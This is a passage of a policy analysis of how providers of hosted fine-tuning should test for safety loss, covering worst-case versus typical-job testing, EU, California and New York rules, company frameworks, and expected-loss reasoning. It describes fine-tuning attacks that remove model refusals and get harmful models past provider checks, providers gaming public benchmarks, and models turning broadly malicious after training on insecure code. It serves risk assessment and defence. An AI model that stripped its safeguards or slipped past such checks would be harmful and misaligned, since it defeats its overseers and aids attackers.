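Providers also have an incentive to game tests. If a regulator or customer judged services by their average score on seven public datasets, a provider could adjust its training software to protect refusals on those seven and do little for other datasets. A not-to-exceed limit would help. The provider would promise that no job within a stated range of settings and data types exceeds a given harm score, and an outside tester would choose the jobs. This would be easier to enforce than a limit on W over all permitted jobs,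 though a badly drawn range could leave out dangerous jobs, just as the EPA's zone left out city traffic.

### Circuits: corners or random samples

No two transistors on a chip are quite alike, and their speed also depends on voltage and temperature. Designers check that a circuit will work despite this variation, but there is no single official rule for how to do so. In corner analysis, they simulate the circuit with every factor at an extreme, such as slow transistors, low voltage and high temperature. In Monte Carlo analysis, they simulate hundreds or thousands of randomly varied copies and count the failures.

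The better method depends on whether the variations occur together. Suppose a signal passes through 25 gates, each taking 10 picoseconds on average with a standard deviation of 1. A corner that makes every gate slow by three standard deviations gives

25 × (10 + 3) = 325 picoseconds.

If the gates vary independently, slow ones tend to balance fast ones, and three standard deviations for the whole path comes to

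25 × 10 + 3 × √25 × 1 = 265 picoseconds.

A designer who used the corner would allow for a delay that almost never occurs, and might make the chip slower or larger for no benefit. But if a factory fault slowed every gate on the chip together, 325 would be the right delay to allow for.

An attacker on a tuning service is like the factory fault, because they can choose every dangerous setting at once. Ordinary customers are more like the independent gates. If 10% of them chose each of four risky settings independently, only one job in 10,000 would have all four. The real share is probably higher, since a customer chasing accuracy may raise the learning rate and the number of epochs together. Corners are therefore better suited to the worst-case test and random samples to the typical-job test, which is roughly how designers use the two methods.

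Testing at corners can also miss faults that random sampling finds. Some amplifiers need two transistors to match closely. An ordinary corner makes both transistors fast or both slow, so they still match and the amplifier works. A Monte Carlo run varies them separately, which reveals that the amplifier fails when they don't match.

Designers also can't assume they know where the worst corner is. Transistors used to be slowest when hot, but on newer chips running at low voltage they can be slowest when cold, so designers had to add more corners. The worst case was similarly surprising in one fine-tuning experiment, where harm peaked at middle values of batch size and dataset size.

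### When does the comparison hold?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any company continues a large reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as organised arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is far from matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. It says that doing so is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

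OpenAI was writing about its own training runs, but the difficulty applies to customers' jobs too. An aircraft engineer can calculate the stress in a wing from the load on it. Even so, US rules accept calculation alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to test. Nobody can yet reliably calculate a tuned model's harm score from its training file, so by that standard a provider would have to test everything.

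Testing beyond the expected level is also less informative for fine-tuning than for wings. A wing that holds at 1.5 times the limit load will hold at 1.4, but a model that is safe after 15 epochs might be less safe after 10, since harm sometimes falls with more training. The factor of 1.5 can't be applied to training data, because there is no defined way to make a file 1.5 times as risky as a set of contract summaries.

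A provider could apply the safety factor to the result instead. If it considered a harm score of 30% unacceptable, it could require every tested job to stay below 20%. That margin would cover modest errors, but not the gap that Kim and colleagues found between Alpaca and ORCA (18.5% and 0.2% of harmful prompts answered). A tester who chose ORCA would have needed a factor of about 90.

Some of these problems exist because the field is young. Aircraft designers adopted a safety factor before they could predict loads well, then replaced guesses with flight records over decades. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a former safety lead's call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before companies release their most advanced models. Neither depends on a mature science, so a provider could require two independent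 checks on each job now. Risk assessments like those for reactors would take longer, because they need data on how often things go wrong.

A provider could run its records of customers' jobs on each new base model, even if it released new models often, as long as it had permission to keep the files. Aircraft makers similarly have to test every new design, but they can use existing records of gusts. The provider would have to watch for changes in use, as with the B-47, since customers will probably ask a stronger model to do different things.

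The comparison with aircraft is therefore closest for honest customers doing familiar jobs, where a provider can collect records and the customer isn't looking for a weakness. It fails for attackers because, unlike turbulence, they can study a system and adapt their methods to defeat it. The nuclear security and opioid cases are better guides to their behavior.

All these fields also depend on learning from failures and near misses. After Flight 587, investigators could compare the crash with earlier flights in which the fin had held, because they knew how far each flight had exceeded the fin's limit load. Microsoft stores only its verdict on each tuned model, which is like recording whether the fin held but not the load on it.

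## What do laws, codes and company policies require?

The European Union probably has the most detailed public rules on this subject. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide the most advanced AI models to test them and to assess and reduce their risks. The Act doesn't explain how to test a model that customers can retrain, but a code of practice drafted by independent experts partly does. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following it. Other companies must show compliance by other adequate means. The signatories include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Mistral, which have all sold fine-tuning. Thinking Machines has also sold it but isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

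### What the EU Code requires

The table summarises the most relevant parts of the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The last column is an interpretation, because the chapter has no separate rules for hosted fine-tuning.

| Part of the Code | What signatories must do | What a tuning provider might do |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2 | Draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could | Run a worst-case search with a chosen attacker's skills and budget |
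| Appendix 3.2 | Match the tools and software people are expected to use with the model | Test tuned models with the tools customers can connect |
| Measure 5.1 | Make safeguards robust enough against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks | Limit the permitted jobs and check each one |
| Appendix 3.3 | Measure how well the safeguards work, including under fine-tuning attacks | Search for the worst job that would pass the check |
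| Measure 4.1 | Include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation | Justify the gap between the highest score found and the limit |

Appendix 3.2 comes close to requiring both a worst-case and a typical-job test. Its first requirement amounts to a worst-case test by an attacker with limited resources. The second concerns the "expected use context", which Samwald and colleagues explain as equivalent tools and surrounding software. A provider could meet this requirement by testing the base model with a browser and a terminal, without running any jobs like those of its customers. The appendix therefore requires realistic conditions of use but not an estimate of T, the average harm score over real jobs.

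The Code also leaves the misuser largely undefined. It is precise about one kind of outsider who might steal a model's weights, a team of roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. For misuse, each signatory writes its own scenarios and matches its testing to the attackers in them. One company could imagine a novice with $1,000 and another a specialist team with $1 million, and both could say they had followed the appendix. A provider that wanted something closer to the fixed attacker used in nuclear security could borrow the Code's description of the weight thieves.

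The safety margin has no fixed size either, unlike the factor of 1.5 for aircraft. It has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model's abilities after the test, and people getting round the safeguards. In the earlier invented example, the provider's limit was 60 and its highest estimate was 51, so under the Code it would have to explain why a margin of 9 points was enough. It would also have to consider how accurate similar assessments had been. If its previous estimates had been 12 points too low, it would struggle to defend a margin of 9.

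The Code's definition of "model" can cover customers' models. Signatories have to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those that people use widely. A helpful-only version counts as one with few or no safeguards. A customer's tuned model that answers a million requests a day might count as widely used, but the law firm's summary writer almost certainly wouldn't.

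Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Outsiders could then check the ceiling a provider calculated for fine-tuning jobs that only remove refusals. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the provider must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as they can, which makes it harder to mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

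### Does every job need a new assessment?

If a signatory to the Code deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code lists further training as an example of such a change. It doesn't settle whether a customer's fine-tuning job counts, and fully assessing each of several hundred thousand jobs would be unworkable.

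Signatories to the Code don't have to repeat work that still applies, so a provider could reasonably argue that one worst-case study covers every job within its limits. It couldn't make the same argument from a random sample of jobs, because the sample might miss a dangerous one. The provider would need to reassess if it raised the maximum number of epochs, added a training method or opened tuning on a stronger model, since each of these changes can make the worst possible job more dangerous.

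Signatories also have to monitor a model after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider could add the average harm scores of its customers' models to this monitoring, but the Code doesn't specifically require it.

### Which harms does the Code leave out?

The safety chapter covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the AI Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though a provider can contest this. According to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text with commentary, the drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules.

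Signatories must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, but only ones specific to highly capable models. Samwald and colleagues mention public mental health, discrimination and hateful or violent content among the possibilities.

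Most safety loss in ordinary customer jobs therefore falls outside the chapter. Suppose a shop tunes a chatbot on its old support chats, and the chatbot starts insulting customers or explaining how to commit simple fraud. This harms the shop and its customers, but much weaker models can do the same. Even if it happened in 5% of jobs, the provider might have no duty under the chapter to measure it.

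If a model is capable enough, some accidents could count as loss-of-control risks, because the Code lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source of loss of control. A model that became malicious after training on insecure code and could act on its own for days would be much more worrying than a chatbot that only talked about enslaving humans. The provider of a model that capable would have good reason to test the effects of flawed customer data, even if no attacker were involved.

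### When does a customer become the provider?

A customer who changes a model enough can take on the legal duties of a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

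Training computation is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Because the original model and the tuned one have the same N, a customer would have to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

If the developer used 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 3.3 trillion. A customer who trained on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, for OpenAI's maximum of 50 epochs, would process 2.5 billion tokens, or about 1/1,300 of the threshold. If the law firm trained for three epochs on its 200 summaries, and each had 2,000 tokens, it would process 1.2 million tokens, nearly 3 million times fewer than the threshold. Reinforcement tuning takes more computing because the model also has to generate answers, but an ordinary job would still be far below the threshold.

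A hosted customer usually can't do this calculation, because providers of closed models rarely publish how much computing they used. The customer instead compares the job's computing with a third of a fixed figure, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. Ordinary jobs again fall well below that threshold. The Commission thinks few modifications currently qualify, and describes the test as mainly for the future.

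Computing is a sensible measure of how much a customer might have added to a model's abilities, but a poor measure of whether the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The European Commission's underlying question is whether a change significantly alters a model's risk. A job as cheap as the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo could do that with a tiny fraction of the computing in the Commission's rough test. The threshold looks firmer in the Commission's *General FAQ*, where customers become providers only if they exceed it. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

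The original provider therefore remains the main company with duties under these rules. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission decides case by case whether the provider or the customer has modified a model, and when a model is fine-tuned through an online service, control of the weights may be an important factor. The provider controls the weights on a hosted service, which strengthens the case that the duties stay with the provider. If the Commission decided that the provider had made the change, the tuned model would count as a further stage in the life of the provider's own model, and the duty to assess risks throughout that life would extend to it.

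The answer is less obvious when one company develops the model and another hosts the tuning, as with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's platform. Microsoft runs the jobs and the checks, but OpenAI trained the model and knows most about its dangerous abilities. They would need to share results to test the service properly.

A customer who crossed the threshold with a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and meet the same safety obligations as other providers of such models. This would be awkward for a hosted customer, who can't see the weights or make a helpful-only version and so would depend on the original provider for much of the testing.

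### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order companies to reduce a risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that skipped a €1 million worst-case study to save money could face a fine of up to €300 million.

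The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments afterwards. None of the questions Uuk describes is specifically about fine-tuning.

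Uuk also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check. This is particularly important for worst-case tests, because an official who received the score without the search method, the attacker's budget and the failed attempts would have little basis for judging it.

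Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but left these rules largely unchanged. The amendments delayed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Before the amendments passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay wouldn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

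From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people who haven't consented. The ban could affect a tuning service whether or not its base model poses a systemic risk. A provider that tested only for biology and cyberattacks would miss this content, although OpenAI's and Microsoft's checks on each job already cover some sexual content.

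Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4.1 is one of them, but OpenAI plans to shut it down before the deadline. GPT-5 gets no extension because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Microsoft's reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 is therefore a more likely early test of the rules than OpenAI's own tuning service, which is closing.

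### California, New York and federal guidance

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The operation count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Running a small fine-tuning job on someone else's model doesn't make a customer a frontier developer.

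California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers choose their own tests, and the law doesn't require them to simulate a fine-tuning attack or sample their customers' fine-tuning jobs.

The law does address changes to a model after release. A developer has to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and a large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. The law leaves open whether selling fine-tuning on an existing model would count as a substantial modification. A company could fill this gap without any change to the law by stating in its framework that opening or widening a tuning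 service triggers a new report.

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to requiring a worst-case test. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made large developers describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's. It requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, so it leaves them mostly free to choose which fine-tuning jobs to test.

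Federal guidance has no legal force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, drafted AI 800-1 to give advice on misuse of powerful models. In the second public draft, NIST quotes a definition that includes models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still count as dangerous under this definition if a cheap fine-tuning job would make it comply. The definition comes from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST wrote the draft mainly for the companies that first develop a model.

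### What have the companies promised?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models. SB 53 now requires large developers to have such a framework, but they still write their own standards and revise them often. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026. The wording discussed here dates from 2023 to 2025, so it is a more reliable guide to what each company has thought worth testing than to what it promises now.

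OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, set out to measure the "worst known case". For each kind of danger, the company planned to test versions of the model that it had fine-tuned for that misuse, without safeguards. This is close to a worst-case test, but "known" limits it to the most dangerous version OpenAI's staff knew how to make.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework bases testing on a particular attacker instead of the worst known case. OpenAI said it would approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get the model to do, using a version that hardly ever refuses and the best available supporting software. How far testers should go depends on the access OpenAI expects people to have. The framework gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release, and OpenAI used this approach in its study of gpt-oss. The framework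 also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Hosted customers fall between the cases that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework spells out. They have more access than someone who can only send prompts, but much less than someone with the weights. The framework's logic implies that OpenAI should test whatever training it sells, because it expects people to have that access. But this isn't explicit, and a reader could take the example to mean that fine-tuning matters only for open weights. Adding a sentence about hosted customers would settle the question.

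In the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from October 2024 and 2025, Anthropic also planned to test models without the training that makes them refuse. It would consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, supporting software and expert prompts. At a minimum, its staff would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Anthropic justified this by assuming that attackers might trick the model or steal its weights. The same tests would give a useful ceiling for a hosted service, but Anthropic didn't present them as a way to find the most harmful job a paying customer could run.

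Under Anthropic's policy, a model was also due for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up. In the May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to evaluate models after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies were mainly concerned that a model's measured abilities would go out of date as methods improved. If a provider doubled the permitted number of epochs the day after a test, a rule based on the calendar wouldn't trigger a new one.

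The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes testing models with suitable supporting software "and other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but the passage doesn't name it. Google has sold hosted tuning, so what the framework covers depends considerably on whether testers include it.

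None of these framework versions commits its company to measuring how customers' ordinary fine-tuning jobs affect refusals. This is understandable, because the frameworks cover catastrophic dangers, which a badly tuned support chatbot rarely poses. OpenAI checks each finished model as a condition of its fine-tuning service, so it can change the check's categories or thresholds without revising its framework.

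## When does each kind of test lead to the wrong decision?

Laws and company policies mostly let the provider choose which test to run. A provider that chooses badly can open a service that helps someone do serious harm, or close one that would have safely served thousands of customers. Each kind of test can lead to either mistake when used alone.

### Arguments for testing the worst case

Attackers look for the job most likely to give them what they want, so a provider can't estimate their chances by averaging over everyone else's jobs. Typical-job and worst-case tests can give very different results on a single service. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to fulfil unsafe requests after ordinary tuning through OpenAI, so it would easily have passed a typical-job test. But Egler and colleagues got eight harmful models past the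 checks on the same service.

Attackers can choose any fine-tuning job but can try only a limited number. Suppose a provider's own staff need three months to find a dangerous job, while its checks and bans limit an outsider to about ten attempts. Closing the service because of what the staff found would probably be a mistake. A search for the worst job can justify a decision only if the searchers have roughly the same resources as an attacker.

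Another argument for the worst-case test is that severe harm may need only one success. If one customer gets real help with a biological weapon, the safety of the other 99,999 models doesn't reduce that harm. The argument is convincing for harms that need only a few answers, because the provider can't take back an answer once the customer has copied it. It is weaker for harms like fraud, because a model that writes scam messages does most of its damage over thousands of requests, and a hosted provider can notice the traffic and switch the model off.

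The worst case also doesn't depend on which jobs customers run, so a provider needn't repeat the test when the mix of jobs shifts. But if someone publishes a better attack, the provider's estimate becomes too low even though the service hasn't changed. The helpful-only ceiling stays valid longer because a new way of removing refusals doesn't raise it.

### Arguments for testing typical jobs

Nearly everyone who uses a tuned model uses one that an honest customer made. If 2% of those models became less safe during tuning, a provider that tests only for biological weapons won't find out. But the provider has to weigh the severity of each harm as well as the number of people affected, because a support chatbot that insults 10,000 shoppers does much less damage than one successful attack on a hospital network.

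A stronger argument is that a worst-case test can fail every useful service. Henderson and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20. If a provider switches off its checks and scores tuned models by the share of harmful requests they answer, almost any service that accepts customers' own examples will score close to 100%. The provider can't use that result to compare two services or decide which limit to tighten. It could close the service, but it might be more likely to ignore the test.

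This is mostly a problem with the harm score. Answering a harmful request matters much less if the answer is useless. After OpenAI trained away nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, the model still passed the company's worst-case test, because Wallace and colleagues measured what it could do in biology and cybersecurity rather than how often it refused. A provider can also measure capability, and count only the jobs that would get past its checks.

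Worst-case testing also does little to show which everyday jobs need fixing. A search for the highest score ends with a few extreme recipes, and a provider could block all of them without helping the law firm or the shop. A sample of real jobs can show that most failures come from, say, chatbots trained on general conversation. The provider has to sort the sample by type of job to see this, because an overall failure rate of 2% wouldn't show which jobs were failing.

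### An expected-loss example

One way to compare the two dangers is to multiply the number of jobs by the chance that each does harm and by the severity of that harm. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Source of harm | Jobs a year | Chance of harm per job | Cost of each harm | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss of safety | 100,000 | 2% | $500 | $1 million |
| Malicious jobs | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
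| Malicious jobs, if the chance is a hundred times lower | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $100,000 |

Ten malicious jobs account for ten times as much expected loss as all the accidents at the higher chance, and a tenth as much at the lower chance. The two losses are equal when the chance is 1 in 100,000.

The provider should judge each test by how much loss it can prevent, so the larger loss isn't automatically the one to spend money on. Suppose a worst-case study costs $1 million and leads to changes that halve the malicious loss. It saves $5 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000, but only $50,000 if it is 1 in 1,000,000. The study pays for itself within a year if the chance is above 1 in 50,000. Testing 25 recent models a week costs under $4,000 a year, as worked out above, and could save far more by revealing which jobs to repair. The weekly testing is therefore worth doing at either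 probability, and the uncertainty affects only the decision about the worst-case study.

A provider can't learn that probability from its own history. If each malicious job had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a provider that ran ten such jobs a year would have a 99% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster. If the risk per job were a hundred times lower, that chance would be 99.99%. A decade without a disaster would therefore hardly help the provider tell which risk it faced.

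A provider that can't decide between the two estimates could average them, but the higher one mostly determines the result. If the provider thinks the higher figure has a 9% chance of being right and the lower one 91%, the malicious loss averages about $1 million, the same as the accidental loss. A provider can therefore have good reason to test for the malicious danger even when it is fairly confident that the danger is tiny.

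The size of the disaster is uncertain too. If a $100 billion disaster were one-fifth as likely as a $10 billion one, it would add $20 million to the expected loss, twice as much as the smaller disaster. The total would then depend mostly on the largest disaster the provider considers.

### What if nobody knows the probability?

Economists distinguish risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from Knightian uncertainty, where they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) argues that such uncertainty is real, contrary to a standard view in economics, and that AI may be one of the problems it affects. There is no agreed way to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty, and Sunstein ends the essay with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

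One rule for these cases is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This is called minimax when applied to losses and maximin when applied to gains. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require probabilities, but it can lead to a very different choice from minimising expected loss.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tuning service brings its customers and owner $20 million a year in benefits. The provider could sell it to anyone, or narrow it by checking customers' identities and dropping the riskiest training method. Narrowing costs $6 million in lost benefits and makes a disaster ten times less likely. Accidents cost $1 million either way. If p is the chance that a malicious job on the open service causes a $10 billion disaster, and there are ten such jobs a year, the expected net benefits in millions of dollars are

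open to anyone: 19 − 100,000p

narrowed: 13 − 10,000p

closed: 0.

| Option | p = 1 in 1,000,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 500 | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone | 18.9 | 9 | −181 | A $10 billion disaster |
| Narrowed | 13.0 | 12 | −7 | A $10 billion disaster |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lost benefits |

A provider that maximises expected benefit should sell to anyone if p is below about 1 in 15,000, close the service if p is above about 1 in 770, and narrow it if p is in between. A provider that follows minimax should close the service at every value of p, even one in a trillion. It also has no reason to prefer the narrowed service to the open one, because a disaster is possible with both. Minimax is therefore a poor rule for choosing limits, since most limits make a disaster less likely without making it impossible.

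A more practical rule is to agree on a range for p and compare the options at its most pessimistic value. If the range runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, the narrowed service is the best option, with an expected benefit of $12 million at 1 in 10,000, but if the range extends to 1 in 500, closing the service is better.

The decision then depends on the top of the range, where a worst-case test is most useful. If a team with expert data and plenty of time can't get a tuned model through the difficult steps of a biological attack, the provider has grounds to lower its most pessimistic figure. If the team succeeds easily, the provider has to raise it. But the test measures capability, not harm, so it doesn't measure p directly. Treating a frightening score as proof of a likely disaster is the same error as treating a clean record as proof of safety.

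### What does a hosted model add to the ones anyone can download?

The table above assumes that closing the service prevents the disaster. That may be wrong, because an attacker who can't use a hosted model can download another one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a tuning service, the expected loss it adds is

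N × (p − p₀) × L,

where N is the number of malicious customers, p is each one's chance of causing the disaster with the service, p₀ is their chance with the best alternative, and L is the cost. In the example, the malicious loss was $10 million with p at 1 in 10,000. If those customers would have had 80% of that chance with a downloaded model, the service adds only $2 million. At 95%, it adds $500,000, which is less than the accidents cost.

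Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones range from about three months to ten. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general capability index and found a gap of 93 days on 3 December 2026, but noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a wider gap in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

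A provider that relies on public tests could also overestimate the capability of the models an attacker can download. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with unpublished questions.

A gap between the best models matters only if the provider sells tuning on one of them, and so far providers have mostly sold tuning on older models. GPT-4.1 scores 137.6 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, below OpenAI's own open model gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and well below Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, at 151.6. Even GPT-5, at 150.0, is about level with Kimi K2.6.

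However, a model can match a rival on average and still be far behind at the most dangerous task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3, a newer open model, with the strongest closed models. CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which is running its own code on the target, while the strongest closed models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A hosted service built on one of those closed models would have added far more danger than a comparison of average scores suggested.

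That advantage didn't last long. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, another open model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could build complete attacks on its own. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted a model with the same kind of ability to trusted defenders. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) then used GLM-5.3 to attack recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 in computing.

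People disagree about how much harm follows from this. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by an earlier view that releasing such a model would look more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk", but was nervous about it after a wave of serious software flaws became known in October. If Lambert is right, both p and p₀ may be lower than estimates based on the test scores.

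A provider has to make the comparison separately for each harm. The institute warns that its cybersecurity results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so a provider can't use them to decide that tuning adds nothing in biology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

The most serious objection to this reasoning is that every company can use it. If ten releases in a row each raise the danger by only 5%, the total rises by 63%, yet each company can truthfully say it added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this for open models and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do little after publishing a model's weights. A hosted provider can still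 switch models off, so it has less reason to do so. It should first set an absolute limit, then use the comparison with open models to decide how to respond when a result exceeds that limit.

Low marginal risk is also a much weaker excuse for accidents than for deliberate misuse. If the law firm's model starts giving dangerous advice, the firm's clients are no safer just because Kimi K3 is available to download. As open models catch up with the models on a tuning service, there is less reason to run expensive worst-case studies of that service, but as much reason as before to sample ordinary jobs.

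### One imagined service

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a provider is about to sell supervised and preference tuning on a new model and expects 100,000 jobs a year. It limits each job to ten epochs, caps the learning rate and doesn't let customers chain jobs. It screens every file, tests every finished model, and lets customers connect their models to a web browser.

The provider could use a worst-case test for harms where a single success might cause severe damage that it couldn't undo, and a sample of real jobs for the rest. Before launch, it can sample jobs that customers ran on its previous model, if it has their permission.

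| Harm | Test | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Worst case: a helpful-only model with a browser, then tuning on expert data | Sell only to vetted customers, or don't offer tuning on this model |
| Large cyberattacks | Worst case, compared with the best open model after the same tuning | Drop the method or tool that adds the most ability |
| Broad malice in models that can act on their own | Worst case, using the kinds of data known to cause it | Disconnect tuned models from tools until they pass a longer test |
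| Advice on fraud, self-harm or minor crime | Sample of real jobs, sorted by type | Repair the affected type of job |
| Abuse of the customer's own users | The same sample | Repair the affected type of job, and warn customers |

Suppose the provider considers a biology score of 60 unacceptable. The helpful-only model scores 48. A team raises this to 53 by submitting expert data through the customer's interface. The provider's past searches have fallen up to 5 points short of what others later achieved, so it treats the result as 58 and opens the service.

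Six months later, the provider wants to add reinforcement tuning. The team now reaches 59, or 64 with the same allowance, which is over the limit. The provider then also has to ask, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, whether the new option would add much to what people can already download. It gives the best open model the same expert training, and that model scores 50. Reinforcement tuning would therefore offer attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, so the provider should sell it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or leave it out.

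If the open model had scored 65, withholding the new method would inconvenience honest customers and hardly slow an attacker. The provider could reasonably sell the method with identity checks and close monitoring. The provider would have a much stronger case for closing the whole service if the helpful-only model had scored above 60, no open model came close, and attackers could still get refusal-removing jobs past the checks. A cheap job would then be enough to give someone a dangerous model.

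For everyday harms, the provider tests 300 jobs and six fail, five of them among the 60 that used general conversation data. At that rate, about 1,700 of the 20,000 general conversation jobs it expects in a year would fail. Adding examples of refusals to all 20,000 costs $3 a job, or $60,000 a year. If this halves the failures and each failure costs $500, it saves over $400,000. Doing the same for the other 80,000 jobs would cost $240,000, more than the roughly $80,000 it would save.

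If the repair didn't work, the provider could lower the maximum learning rate for general data or stop accepting such data. Everyday failures alone would rarely justify closing the service. With benefits of $20 million a year and a cost of $500 per failure, 40% of all jobs would have to fail before the losses outweighed the benefits. That holds only if $500 is a fair average, and one unsafe model in an app with a million teenage users could cost far more than all the other failures combined.

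Some changes call for a new worst-case test, some for a new sample and some for both.

| Change | Worst-case test | Sample of real jobs |
|---|---|---|
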